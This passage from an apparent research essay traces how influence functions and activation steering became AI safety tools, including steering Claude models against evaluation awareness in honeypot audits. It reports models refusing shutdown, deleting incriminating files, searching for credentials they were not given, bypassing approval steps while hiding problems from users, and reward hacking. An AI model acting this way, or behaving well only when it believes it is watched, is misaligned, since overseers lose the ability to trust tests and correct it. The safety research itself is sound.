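They also needed a gradient for every training text they considered. To save computation, they processed dozens of queries together and used a word-matching search to choose some of the candidate texts. Even so, they could search only a fraction of the training data.

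In one query, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down, saying that it enjoyed living and learning. For a model with 810 million weights, the 20 most influential training texts merely shared strings of words with the reply. One text, about Anglican bishops in colonial America, contained the word "existing". For the largest model, the most influential text was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay, and another described a man close to death in a desert. Grosse and colleagues took such results to suggest that the model was imitating characters in its training data, not planning in any sophisticated way.

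If that is right, it is reassuring, but the evidence is indirect. The reply came from a model further trained as an assistant, while the influence calculation covered only the original training on general text, so it would not reveal any tendency the model picked up later.

Influence was also spread over many texts, so deleting a handful would probably not have changed the behaviour. The estimates were surprisingly sensitive to word order. A text had almost no influence unless phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer.

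August 2023 is the best date for the first safety demonstration, six years and five months after the finding, because the shutdown query applied the method to a behaviour that worries safety researchers. The date could be earlier if social bias counts as a safety problem, since researchers had used influence functions to detect bias in word embeddings by 2019. It would be later if a demonstration must prove that removing the data changes the behaviour.

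### Filtering data before fine-tuning

Influence functions are better suited to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Researchers have fewer examples to score, and it is practical to retrain the model to check the result.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), a February study led by FAR.AI, applied this approach to emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to misbehave much more widely. The researchers built four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. The bad half contained extreme opinions, harmful medical advice, insecure code or faulty solutions to school maths problems, depending on the dataset. The researchers ranked the examples by influence, removed the most influential ones, retrained the model and had another language model rate its "evilness" from 0 to 100.

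An ordinary influence function starts from one answer, so it can pick up irrelevant details. One model recommended violent revenge in a reply that also mentioned identity checks and free speech laws. The ordinary method suggested that the most influential themes in the training data were legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Concept Influence replaces the gradient for the answer with the gradient of a concept's strength in the model's activations. The researchers measure that strength much as a linear probe would. For the same reply, Concept Influence pointed to conspiracy theories, criminality and historical oppression.

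Kowal and colleagues also showed mathematically that two simpler methods are rough approximations of Concept Influence. Both methods come from, or closely follow, Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors. Projection Difference measures how much more strongly the concept appears in the training reply than in the reply the model would have given anyway. Vector Filter measures the concept only in the training reply.

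For example, the chemistry probe described earlier gave one text a total of 1.5, which would be its Vector Filter score if it were a training reply. If the model's own reply scored 1.4, the Projection Difference would be only 0.1. Vector Filter would rank this example highly, although training on it would hardly change the model.

| Method | What it estimates or measures | Seconds per 1,000 examples |
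|---|---|---|
| Standard influence function | Effect of the example on one answer | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | Effect of the example on the concept | 1,170 |
| Projection Difference | Concept in the training reply, minus concept in the model's own reply | 142 |
| Vector Filter | Concept in the training reply | 57 |

Concept Influence is therefore no faster than the standard method. The approximations do save time, and they save more than the table shows because the timings exclude inverting H. At these speeds, scoring a million examples would take about 13 days with a standard influence function and 16 hours with Vector Filter.

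On all four datasets, removing the highest-ranked examples made the retrained model less evil. Training on the full set of insecure code produced an evilness score of about 1, while training on only the most influential part produced a score about ten times higher. Concept Influence gave the best results throughout. The approximations matched or beat standard influence functions when the bad examples resembled the test questions, as the medical advice and extreme opinions did. With the faulty maths solutions, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely. This is a serious weakness in a safety tool, because a person checking the data would probably also miss harmful examples that look so unlike the behaviour they cause.

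Kowal and colleagues then tried a public collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which about 2% to 3% were toxic. Fine-tuning on all of it raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evilness score from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that Vector Filter rated safest also raised instruction-following to 67, but evilness rose only to 0.8. This was the best result from many combinations of method and dataset size, so some of its advantage may be luck. The model was also not very evil to begin with.

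Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri (2026), investigated a fault that nobody had planted in OLMo 2 7B, an openly released language model. The model had learned to comply with some harmful requests if they included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. It had refused the same requests before a late stage of training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

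Xiao and Aranguri used a probe to compare the change in the model's behaviour with each of the 378,000 pairs. Removing the 30,000 closest matches and retraining reduced harmful replies by 63%. Many of those pairs seemed mislabelled, because the preferred reply complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Swapping the labels reduced harmful replies by 78%, but slightly lowered the model's performance in maths.

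Once trained, the probe scored the whole dataset for about $30 of computing time. A gradient-based approximation of influence cost about $320 and worked better than the probe only when the researchers removed a small number of pairs. The results are good evidence that tracing bad behaviour to training data is useful, but weaker evidence for using influence functions to do it.

### How much does a high score prove?

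Doubts about accuracy have continued as models have grown. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), several recent studies of language models found only a weak relationship between influence estimates and the actual effects of removing training examples or changing their weight.

A text with a high influence score may also have little to do with the behaviour being studied. If a model gives dangerous medical advice, for example, a harmless article about the same illness could score highly because it uses the same vocabulary. *Under the Influence* (2026) criticises earlier work on pretraining data, the general text a language model is first trained on, for not checking whether high-scoring texts had the relevant property. A 2022 study cited by Kowal and colleagues found that a simple word-matching search could rival or beat influence-based methods at tracing facts to their sources.

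Retraining the model settles whether attributions are correct, but it takes a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours to check its attributions this way, the equivalent of running one GPU for almost eight months. A leading commercial model would require far more.

Different methods can also give different answers, which would be a problem in a safety audit. In Kowal and colleagues' tests, scores from standard influence functions and Concept Influence correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. An auditor could guard against this by requiring the developer to name the method before seeing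 the results.

### Has any developer relied on them?

Developers do trace bad behaviour to training data. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that earlier Claude models sometimes cited instructions from Jones Foods, a company invented for a published experiment, and attributes this to transcripts from the experiment in the models' training data. The company's name is a strong clue to the source, even without an influence function. The card lists attribution graphs, but not influence functions, among its recurring methods for investigating the model's internal workings.

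In May 2026, Anthropic attributed Claude's misbehavior in tests where it worked as an agent mainly to a gap in its safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and included no examples of Claude using tools. Influence functions would have been poorly suited to finding this cause. They can rank the examples in a dataset or estimate the effect of a proposed new one, but they do not reveal which kinds of example are missing.

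Two other candidates fall short. OLMoTrace shows users where passages in a model's output match its training data word for word, but does not estimate whether those documents influenced the output. The developers of the language model Steerling built it to be easier to interpret, and training data attribution is one of their aims. However, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), they write that they do not claim to estimate causal influence at the scale of a trillion tokens.

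A company could be using influence functions without announcing it. Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*, expected most AI companies to keep such tools private and use them to improve their own models. Public access to the tools could reveal what was in the training data, which might help competitors or expose the company to lawsuits. A company could report using the method without offering public access, but would have little commercial reason to.

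### Unfinished, or failed?

The lag for influence functions began in March 2017 and has not ended, because they have no documented use as a safety tool yet. It is already six months longer than the lag for probes and will keep growing until a use is documented, which could happen soon or never.

Calling the method a failure would require evidence that it cannot do the job, or that something needing less computation does it at least as well wherever a developer might need it. The weak match with retraining is some evidence of the first, and the success of probes with a tenth of the computation is some evidence of the second. But Concept Influence, which still uses the full influence calculation, worked on the maths data, where the shortcut needing the least computation sometimes failed. Influence functions may therefore still be useful in difficult cases, or as a check on faster methods.

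Lack of use is weak evidence that a method fails when few people have tried it. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023) reports that the practitioners interviewed were generally unaware of data attribution, so they did not use it even where it would have suited their work. Large developers had a better reason not to use it, because nobody had shown that it worked on their biggest models. In mid-2024, Cheng and colleagues estimated that efficient and accurate attribution for such models was two to five years away. One obstacle was storage. Keeping a compressed gradient for each of 60 billion training texts would take about a petabyte (a million gigabytes), which they considered feasible for a large company.

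Their estimate runs from mid-2026 to mid-2029, so it has not yet proved wrong. It may be optimistic, because Juhan Bae, one of the report's four authors, also helped to develop the method. Meeting it also depends on more than faster computation. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) noted that researchers still had no theoretically sound way to attribute behaviour learned through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. Developers now rely heavily on it, so a method that covers only fixed examples could miss the stage of training where a dangerous behaviour began.

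If a developer adopts Vector Filter instead, that should not count as the end of the lag for influence functions. Kowal and colleagues derived Vector Filter as an approximation of their method, but it uses neither training gradients nor a Hessian, and it comes from research on directions in a model's activations.

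## How did activation steering reach safety audits so quickly?

Activation steering took two years and four months to get from a forum post in May 2023 to an audit of a commercial model in September 2025. In between, researchers found it unreliable for controlling models. This unreliability matters less in an audit, because the auditor can steer a model on a few hundred test prompts, discard any garbled replies and compare the rest with the model's normal behaviour.

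### Moving activations along a direction

A probe measures a model's activations along a direction, and steering pushes them along it. Researchers usually find the direction by subtracting the average of one set of activations from the average of another, as Anthropic did to build its sleeper-agent probes. Suppose a layer has two activations, which average (3, 1) for texts about chemistry and (1, 2) for other texts. The direction is (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1).

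While the model runs, the researchers add a multiple of this direction to the layer's activations:

h′ = h + c × v

Here h is the activations, v is the direction and c is the strength. If h is (1, 1) and c is 0.5, the new activations are (2, 0.5). The chemistry probe described earlier, with weights of 1 and −1, would score the original activations at 0.5 and the new ones at about 0.82. Later layers process the new activations as usual, so the model should become more likely to write about chemistry.

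A negative strength suppresses the concept. With c = −0.5, the activations become (0, 1.5) and the probe's score falls to about 0.18. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so its normal behaviour returns as soon as the researchers stop adding the direction.

### From word arithmetic to language models

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues showed that word embeddings support a kind of arithmetic. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a list of numbers close to the one for "queen". Alec Radford, Luke Metz and Soumith Chintala did something similar with an image generator in November 2015. They averaged the inputs that produced smiling women, subtracted the average for women with neutral expressions and added the average for neutral men. The generator then produced smiling men. Their method changed the network's input rather than the activations inside it.

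In May 2022, Nishant Subramani, Nivedita Suresh and Matthew Peters steered the language model GPT-2 by adding vectors (lists of numbers) to its activations. For each sentence in a collection, they searched for a vector that made the model reproduce that sentence almost perfectly. They could also change a sentence's sentiment by adding the difference between the average vectors for positive and negative sentences.

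A year later, Alex Turner and colleagues steered a model without the search. They ran a larger version of GPT-2 on the words "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it continued a different text. Prompts that would normally lead to insults now often led to declarations of affection. They described this on the forum LessWrong in May 2023 and published a paper in August.

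The finding date is May 2023, when Turner and colleagues gave the first public demonstration that a direction taken from a pair of prompts could change how a language model responds to other prompts. They had steered a small maze-solving network in a similar way two months earlier. Counting from Subramani and colleagues' paper instead would make the lag three years and four months, still much shorter than for probes. The finding counts as exploratory because nobody had a working use for steering yet, although Turner and colleagues hoped from the beginning that it would help to make AI safe.

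The first safety demonstration came only a month later, in June 2023, when Kenneth Li and colleagues used probes to find which parts of a model best distinguished true answers from false ones, and steered only those parts. On a test built around common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers from Alpaca, a model based on Meta's LLaMA, rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. Stronger steering made the answers less helpful, partly because a model can avoid saying anything false by declining to answer. Like Burns and colleagues' early test of probes, this test measured mistakes more than deliberate deception.

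Two more papers that year extended the method. In October, Andy Zou and colleagues used directions to detect and control concepts such as honesty and power-seeking, and called the approach representation engineering. In December, Nina Rimsky and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition, which averages the differences over hundreds of pairs of examples to reduce the influence of any one pair's accidental features. They used it to increase or decrease sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Llama 2, and it had an effect beyond those of prompting and fine-tuning. Evan Hubinger, a co-author, worked at Anthropic, so the company had someone who knew the method almost two years before the audit.

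### Asking the model worked better

Steering can backfire on some prompts even when it works on average. If it makes a behaviour 30 percentage points more likely on 70% of prompts and 20 points less likely on the rest, the average is a 15-point increase. Daniel Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that the effects of steering vectors varied widely from prompt to prompt, and that for some behaviours, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on many prompts. Anthropic tried to reduce social biases by steering that year and found that a direction associated with one kind of bias could also affect another, and that very strong steering damaged the model's general abilities.

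AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues released in January 2025, compared steering with the simplest alternative, which is to ask the model for what you want. The researchers tried to get two versions of Google's Gemma 2 to include each of 500 concepts in their replies. Another model gave each reply three grades from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a low grade reduced it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three gives zero.

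Prompting scored about 0.9 on average, compared with about 0.24 for directions made by subtracting averages and about 0.17 for directions from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to break activations down into a few components, called features, which researchers label by reading the texts that activate them. Subtracting averages was among the best methods for detecting a concept, which helps explain why probes succeeded while steering struggled.

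AxBench gives a company that wants a chatbot to behave in a certain way good reason to write a better prompt rather than steer the model. But an auditor may be testing a model that behaves well because it has recognised the test, and telling it that the situation is real may only strengthen that recognition. Steering can weaken the model's internal representation of a test without adding anything to the prompt. The auditor's main alternative is to make the test more realistic.

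In July 2025 Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues made it easier to find directions in a model's activations that correspond to personality traits, which they called persona vectors. A language model took a description of a trait, such as "evil", and wrote instructions to encourage or discourage it, along with questions likely to bring it out. The persona vector was the average activation for replies that showed the trait minus the average for replies that didn't. Steering a model against a trait after training reduced the trait but also lowered the model's general ability.

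Adding the unwanted vector during fine-tuning worked better. Because the vector already pushed the model towards the trait, training changed the weights less in that direction, and the researchers removed the vector afterwards. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic co-authored the paper, and two months later the company published an audit that used steering.

### What happened when Sonnet 4.5 stopped noticing the test

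Claude Sonnet 4.5 often remarked during safety tests that someone seemed to be testing it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it makes good results harder to trust. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, one of the outside testers, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes using a sparse autoencoder to compare the final model with a version from early in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On tests of misbehaviour, several features related to fake or fictional content were among those that had strengthened most. Anthropic's researchers selected ten features that might support evaluation awareness. They made four more vectors by subtracting the activations for pairs of prompts, such as a pair that introduced a scenario as fictional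 or as real. They then repeated the tests while steering against each of the 14 vectors.

The main test consisted of 100 "honeypots", invented situations designed to elicit bad behavior from the model, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The table shows the results for this test and two others.

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, most effective steering | Claude Sonnet 4, no steering |
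|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

The often-repeated figures of 0% and about 8% are accurate, but they come from one test and the vectors with the largest effect. Most of the 14 vectors produced misaligned actions on at most 5% of the honeypots, and some produced none. The unsteered result is also less impressive than it looks, because Anthropic had trained the model on very similar scenarios.

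If the 100 prompts were a random sample of such situations, a result of 8% would be compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%. The increase from zero is probably real, especially since steering against ten randomly chosen features caused no misaligned actions. But the test is too small to show that the steered Sonnet 4.5 behaved better than its predecessor, which misbehaved on only two or three more prompts.

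Suppressing evaluation awareness in an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 caused more misaligned actions than in the final model, and in some cases more than in Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explained part of the improvement during training, but that the model had also improved in other ways. Suppression did not change the results on the financial crimes test, which supports this conclusion, although the model seldom mentioned being tested there.

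The researchers also steered the model in 50 longer conversations run by an AI auditor. In one, Sonnet 4.5 managed a mine whose toxic runoff was reaching nearby villages. Normally the model recognised the situation as a test and refused to take part. When the researchers suppressed a feature for fake or suspicious content, the model kept maximising production after learning that people were falling ill. Most of the increase in bad behaviour came from following harmful instructions, and the model did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

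### Four ways to explain the increase

The most worrying explanation is that the model behaves well because it expects to be watched. But Anthropic points out that this behaviour doesn't require strategic deception. Recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles, as a sign about shoplifting might remind a customer not to steal.

The steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning. In one honeypot, the steered model worked through its routine tasks and then deleted incriminating files, without any of the deliberation that usually came before such actions. It may have been too impaired to consider the ethics. Steering with random features partly controls for this, but two vectors of the same size can do different amounts of damage.

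A vector can also have effects that its label doesn't describe. Aranguri and Bloom at Goodfire found that the vector contrasting a test with a conversation may also make a model friendlier and more conversational. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that internal experiments supported this. The 2025 audit used the same vector in the file deletion example, where the steered reply began by saying how happy the model was to help. So some of the bad behaviour may have come from eagerness to please rather than from the loss of evaluation awareness.

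These explanations have different implications for safety, but the honeypot results cannot distinguish between them. They also don't estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in ordinary use, where few situations resemble a honeypot. They do show that the good behaviour on this test partly depended on internal representations that seem related to testing, which repeating the test with ordinary prompts could not have shown.

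### Did Anthropic rely on the result?

Anthropic used the audit to judge how far it could trust its own safety tests, and described the results as positive signs that the model was genuinely fairly aligned. The system card identifies the model and the purpose of the test, and a conclusion about the model depended on the result. These details are enough to date the first documented use to September 2025. They are much better evidence than Anthropic's statement that it had "experimented with" attribution graphs.

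However, the account of the experiment does not say that a worse result would have delayed the release. If the standard is explicit evidence of reliance, the lag would be three years and one month, ending in June 2026. That month, in the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic listed its ability to interfere with evaluation-related reasoning among its reasons for confidence in its alignment tests.

### A model with a known secret

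Nobody knows how Sonnet 4.5 would have behaved if it had been certain that the honeypots were real, so the steered results can't be checked against a right answer. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* by training a model whose behaviour they knew in both evaluation and deployment.

Researchers first trained a model on documents stating that it used Python type hints during evaluations but not in real use, and that a certain cue always indicated an evaluation. Type hints are optional notes in code that specify what kind of data to expect. The researchers then rewarded the model for using type hints in evaluations. The finished model wrote more type hints in evaluations than in real use, and steering made it behave during an evaluation as it would in real use.

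The steering vector came from the original model, before this training, so the method did not require first finding out how the trained model represented evaluations. This would be useful if training had made those representations harder to find.

This is the best evidence that steering can do what auditors want. But type hints are a harmless habit that the researchers deliberately tied to an obvious cue. A model might have learned to behave ethically under observation from thousands of different situations, and a single direction might not capture all of them. In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua described this project as similar to Anthropic's audit and already under way, so Anthropic used the method on a commercial model before this controlled test was published.

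### Later audits gave less tidy results

Anthropic repeated the test on later models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Suppressing evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 modestly increased its cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes two interpretations from the system card. The first is that the model might help with misuse more often in real life than the ordinary tests suggest. The second is that checking whether a request is a test might be part of how the model recognises misuse. In that case, it would also make this check when a real criminal used it, and the steered results would overstate the risk of misuse.

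Mowshowitz also notes that steering made Opus 4.6 mention tests less often but may have done little to reduce its unspoken awareness of them. If so, a small change in behaviour is only weakly reassuring, because the model may still have recognised the test.

By April 2026 Anthropic had a more standard procedure. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes steering vectors for recognising a test, having one's outputs monitored and behaving differently when watched. As a control, the researchers steered with vectors from meaningless contrasts, such as between a train arriving at a station and one leaving it. The steering strength was a tenth of the average activation size in the model's middle layer. Stronger steering began to produce strange replies.

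Steering an early version of Mythos Preview to suppress evaluation awareness moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse. Deception rose slightly, but no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The steered model still misbehaved less than unsteered Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also used activation verbalisers, which describe a model's activations in words, to check whether the model was aware of being tested without saying so. In simulated audits, 7.6% of the model's turns showed some evaluation awareness, most of it unspoken. In real internal coding sessions, seven of about 2,700 turns did (about 0.3%). The difference suggests that the model could often tell the simulations from real work.

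Anthropic had Mythos Preview review a draft of the alignment assessment for Claude Opus 4.7, and *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* quotes the review. One of the concerns in the review is that suppressing evaluation awareness increased deceptive behaviour more in Opus 4.7 than in other recent models.

In June 2026, Anthropic reduced the steering strength to 0.01 for Mythos 5 and used 200 scenarios, favouring those in which the model often mentioned tests. Only one vector, for behaving differently when watched, clearly reduced mentions of testing and increased misaligned behaviour. The largest increases were in accepting claims of authorisation that the model could not verify and in bypassing steps that required approval. In the most affected conversations, the model often noted a problem in its private reasoning, then went ahead without telling the user.

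Some control vectors unrelated to testing changed the rate of misaligned behaviour by about as much as the evaluation vector did, which weakens this result. In the Sonnet 4.5 honeypots, random features had caused no misaligned actions. For Mythos 5, the fall in mentions of testing looks specific to the evaluation vector, but the rise in misbehaviour might partly be a general effect of steering.

It is also unclear what the vectors measure. Anthropic estimated evaluation awareness with probes and written descriptions of activations, and by asking the model afterwards whether the situation had seemed real. All three methods could distinguish tests from real use, but their results agreed only weakly on which tests made the model most suspicious. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, argues that Anthropic's assessment of that model underestimated its evaluation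 awareness.

More realistic tests reduce a model's suspicion, up to a point. Scenarios based on real coding sessions aroused the least suspicion in Mythos 5, though still more than actual sessions did. But some of the dangers that auditors most want to test, such as a model finding instructions for escaping from its own computer, would look suspicious however carefully someone wrote the scenario. Steering is most useful for these cases because added realism helps least there.

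The company has also started to apply steering to training. Mythos 5 sometimes represented itself as working for an automated grader, particularly on certain coding tasks. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model declared less often that it had followed instructions, spent less time flagging minor decisions, and received less reward. The content of its solutions changed much less, so awareness of a grader seemed to affect mainly how the model presented its work.

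### Calmer models deleted more files

In its work on Mythos Preview, Anthropic also used emotion vectors, which it made by comparing activations on stories about characters who felt different emotions. The researchers wanted to know why early versions of the model sometimes took destructive actions during coding tasks, such as deleting files without being asked or overwriting a colleague's work. They cut off real transcripts just before a destructive action and had the model continue them with and without steering.

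Steering the model towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more common. Steering it towards frustration or paranoia made them less common, as did persona vectors for traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist". Deliberation seemed to explain the difference. The calmer model was less likely to reason before acting, and reasoning usually drew its attention to the risk.

Transcripts without steering showed the same pattern. Positive emotion vectors were more active before destructive actions than before harmless ones, and the vectors for frustration and careful thinking were less active. The steering effect is therefore probably not just a result of pushing the activations into an unusual state.

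But *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) cites earlier work on Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew and colleagues, in which steering against "calm" increased reward hacking. So did steering towards "desperation", even though the model's writing showed no sign of desperation. Making a model calmer to discourage cheating might therefore make it more likely to delete someone's files.

Peiris suggests that the vectors may represent situations more than emotions. People write about feeling desperate when they are running out of options and relaxed when the way ahead is clear, so a vector made from such stories could capture the situation as well as the feeling. This would explain why the vectors for paranoia, an emotion, and perfectionism, a personality trait, had the same effect, since both suggest a situation that calls for care.

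The two explanations lead to different predictions. Anthropic used sparse autoencoder features to analyse two episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed that it had broken a rule, but did not report emotion vector results for them. Peiris argues that if the emotion vectors did not become more active while concealment features were active, a monitor based on emotions would miss some of the most dangerous behaviour. Until someone runs that comparison, it is safer to treat the emotion labels as rough descriptions.

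Changing the steering strength can also reverse its effect. Anthropic studied a session in which Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given. Suppressing a feature for unsafe code stopped the search, because the model no longer considered searching. Amplifying the same feature also reduced the search, because the model more often recognised the danger and refused. In some other cases, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour, but stronger amplification prevented it. An auditor who tried only one strength could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

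### Other developers and live systems

Anthropic appears to be the only developer to have publicly reported steering a model to suppress its evaluation awareness in a pre-release audit. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, co-wrote Hua and colleagues' paper, but the paper was a research study, not an audit of a Google model. Steering has therefore not reached routine use, though Anthropic has used it on at least six models.

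The use of steering in live systems is less well documented. In May 2024 Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version of Claude that it had steered to be obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge. This showed that steering could run on a public chatbot, but the steering was not used to protect anyone.

Steering vectors may have been used as a safeguard for about two days. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced a hidden safeguard that would make the model less effective at helping people develop rival frontier models, saying it was worried about speeding up AI development elsewhere. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original system card, which listed steering vectors as one of several possible methods and estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

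Researchers objected strongly to a model that might give them worse answers without telling them. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic changed the policy within 48 hours. Fable now passes such requests to an older model and tells the user. The original policy listed steering alongside prompt changes and extra fine-tuning, so it does not establish that Anthropic ever steered its replies to customers.

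## Why did some findings take longer, and could anyone have told in advance?

Developers began using probing and activation steering once they had a problem suited to these methods. The other three findings either did less than people wanted or were passed over for something simpler. Sceptics correctly predicted much of the disappointment but gave little indication that the other two would succeed.

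| Finding | Finding date | First safety demonstration | First documented use | Routine use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | December 2013 | December 2014 | – | – | almost 13 years so far |
| Saliency maps | December 2013 | 2020 | – | – | almost 13 years so far |
| Probing | October 2016 | December 2022 | January 2026 | October 2026 | 9 years 3 months |
| Influence functions | March 2017 | August 2023 | – | – | 9 years 9 months so far |
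| Activation steering | May 2023 | June 2023 | September 2025 | – | 2 years 4 months |

A few of these dates could change. The lag for adversarial examples would end in May 2025 if Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers counted as descended from them. The first safety demonstration for saliency maps could be as early as December 2015.

How quickly a finding gets its first demonstration is a poor guide to how soon it will be used. Adversarial examples had a first demonstration within a year, but nobody has documented a use in the 12 years since. Probing took more than six years to get a first demonstration, then only three more to be used in a public chatbot.

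People usually blame such delays on having no real problem to solve, computing costs, a lack of trustworthy tests, competition from simpler methods, or researchers' lack of access to the most important models. Five cases, only two of them finished, can show that an explanation doesn't account for every delay, but not how much each explanation mattered.

### Was there a problem to solve yet?

Steering fits this explanation best. Nobody needed to suppress a model's awareness of being tested until models often noticed tests. Nanda says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that researchers could not have studied this behaviour even a year earlier, because the models weren't capable enough. The technique was simple and mostly old. Turner and colleagues were already subtracting one prompt's activations from another's in May 2023, so the method existed for most of two years before anyone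 needed it for this purpose.

Much of the wait for probes has the same explanation. In 2016 no chatbot could give anyone serious help with a cyber-attack. Kramár and colleagues justify their monitor by arguing that leading models can now make attackers significantly more capable, and that training models to refuse is not reliable enough. Neither concern applied to the image classifiers that Alain and Bengio probed.

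There has perhaps never been a practical need for work on adversarial examples, since real attackers seldom have to make their changes invisible. Lack of need is a weaker explanation for influence functions, since developers do want to trace bad behaviour to training data and have found other ways to do it. It doesn't explain the delay for saliency maps at all, because researchers were building faulty medical classifiers years ago and there was plenty of demand for a way to inspect them.

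### Cost and trustworthy tests

The amount of computation required clearly held back influence functions. It took more than six years to get from Koh and Liang's small networks to a language model with 52 billion weights, and most of that progress came from approximations that needed less computation. Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation, though its loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures is probably a bigger drawback.

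The amount of computation required cannot explain the other delays. A saliency map takes as little as one gradient calculation, a linear probe takes a weighted sum, and steering takes an addition. Companies wanted probes because they require so little computation, which let them avoid running a second language model on every message.

The explanation that trustworthy tests were lacking fits saliency maps very well. People used the maps for nearly five years before Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the networks to see whether the maps would change, and for more than eight before anyone published the tests with planted hospital tags. The explanation also fits influence functions, because the only convincing check is to retrain the model, which few people can afford to do at full size.

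Adversarial examples have the best tests of the five findings, with a public leaderboard and attackers who adapt to each defence, but they still have no documented use. Anthropic, by contrast, used steering on a commercial model before Hua and colleagues published a test of it with a known right answer. A good test is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for adoption. It may even delay adoption by exposing a weak tool that a company would otherwise have used.

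### Simpler rivals and closed models

Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows how a simple method can replace a sophisticated one. To find out whether post-training had caused the model's misbehaviour, the researchers cut off transcripts just before a bad action and had both the finished model and the version from before post-training continue them. The finished model cheated on tasks and exceeded its instructions more often, but was somewhat less likely to deceive or to take destructive actions.

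Anthropic reports difficulty tracing these changes to particular representations inside the model. Searching the training data for key phrases or commands from the bad behaviour worked in some cases. Finding the training data behind a behaviour was one of the intended uses of influence functions, but a text search can do it without computing gradients.

Saliency maps also had simpler alternatives, such as testing a classifier on X-rays from another hospital or changing part of the image. Anthropic's jailbreak defence resembled ordinary content filters more than it resembled anything in the research on adversarial images.

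Probes were already the simple method that other techniques had to compete with. Whether steering works better than a simpler method depends on the task. Prompting easily outperformed steering in AxBench, but it is of little use for convincing a suspicious model that a test is real.

Access to models matters for live use. In both documented cases, the users were staff at the company that built the model, and outsiders cannot read or change the activations of Gemini or Claude. But outsiders could develop the methods on open models such as GPT-2 and Llama, and people at the large companies knew about these methods early, so limited access explains little of the delay. It explains even less of the delay in image research, which mostly used public networks and pictures. Grosse and colleagues had access to Anthropic's models and their training data in 2023, but more than three years later influence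 functions still have no documented use.

### Which waits could money have shortened?

Spending more on a method won't make it usable sooner if the problem it would address hasn't appeared yet. More money for steering in 2024 might have produced better vectors or an earlier version of Hua and colleagues' controlled test, but it probably would not have produced an earlier audit, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not exist yet.

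Probing involved both kinds of wait. The six years before its first safety demonstration were mostly a wait for language models worth monitoring. Much of the next three years went into developing the method, including handling long inputs. Engineers could have worked on long inputs sooner, but Google's models only began accepting a million tokens in 2024. Extra funding for the method could therefore have saved at most three of the nine years, and probably much less.

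The unfinished cases mainly need better methods, so funding could help, though it might not succeed. Influence functions need to predict the effects of retraining more accurately. Some of the ways saliency maps assign credit to parts of an input have proven limits on what they can reveal, so a funder might do better to support methods that change the input and run the model again. Defences for images also need better methods, but even a much better defence might go unused.

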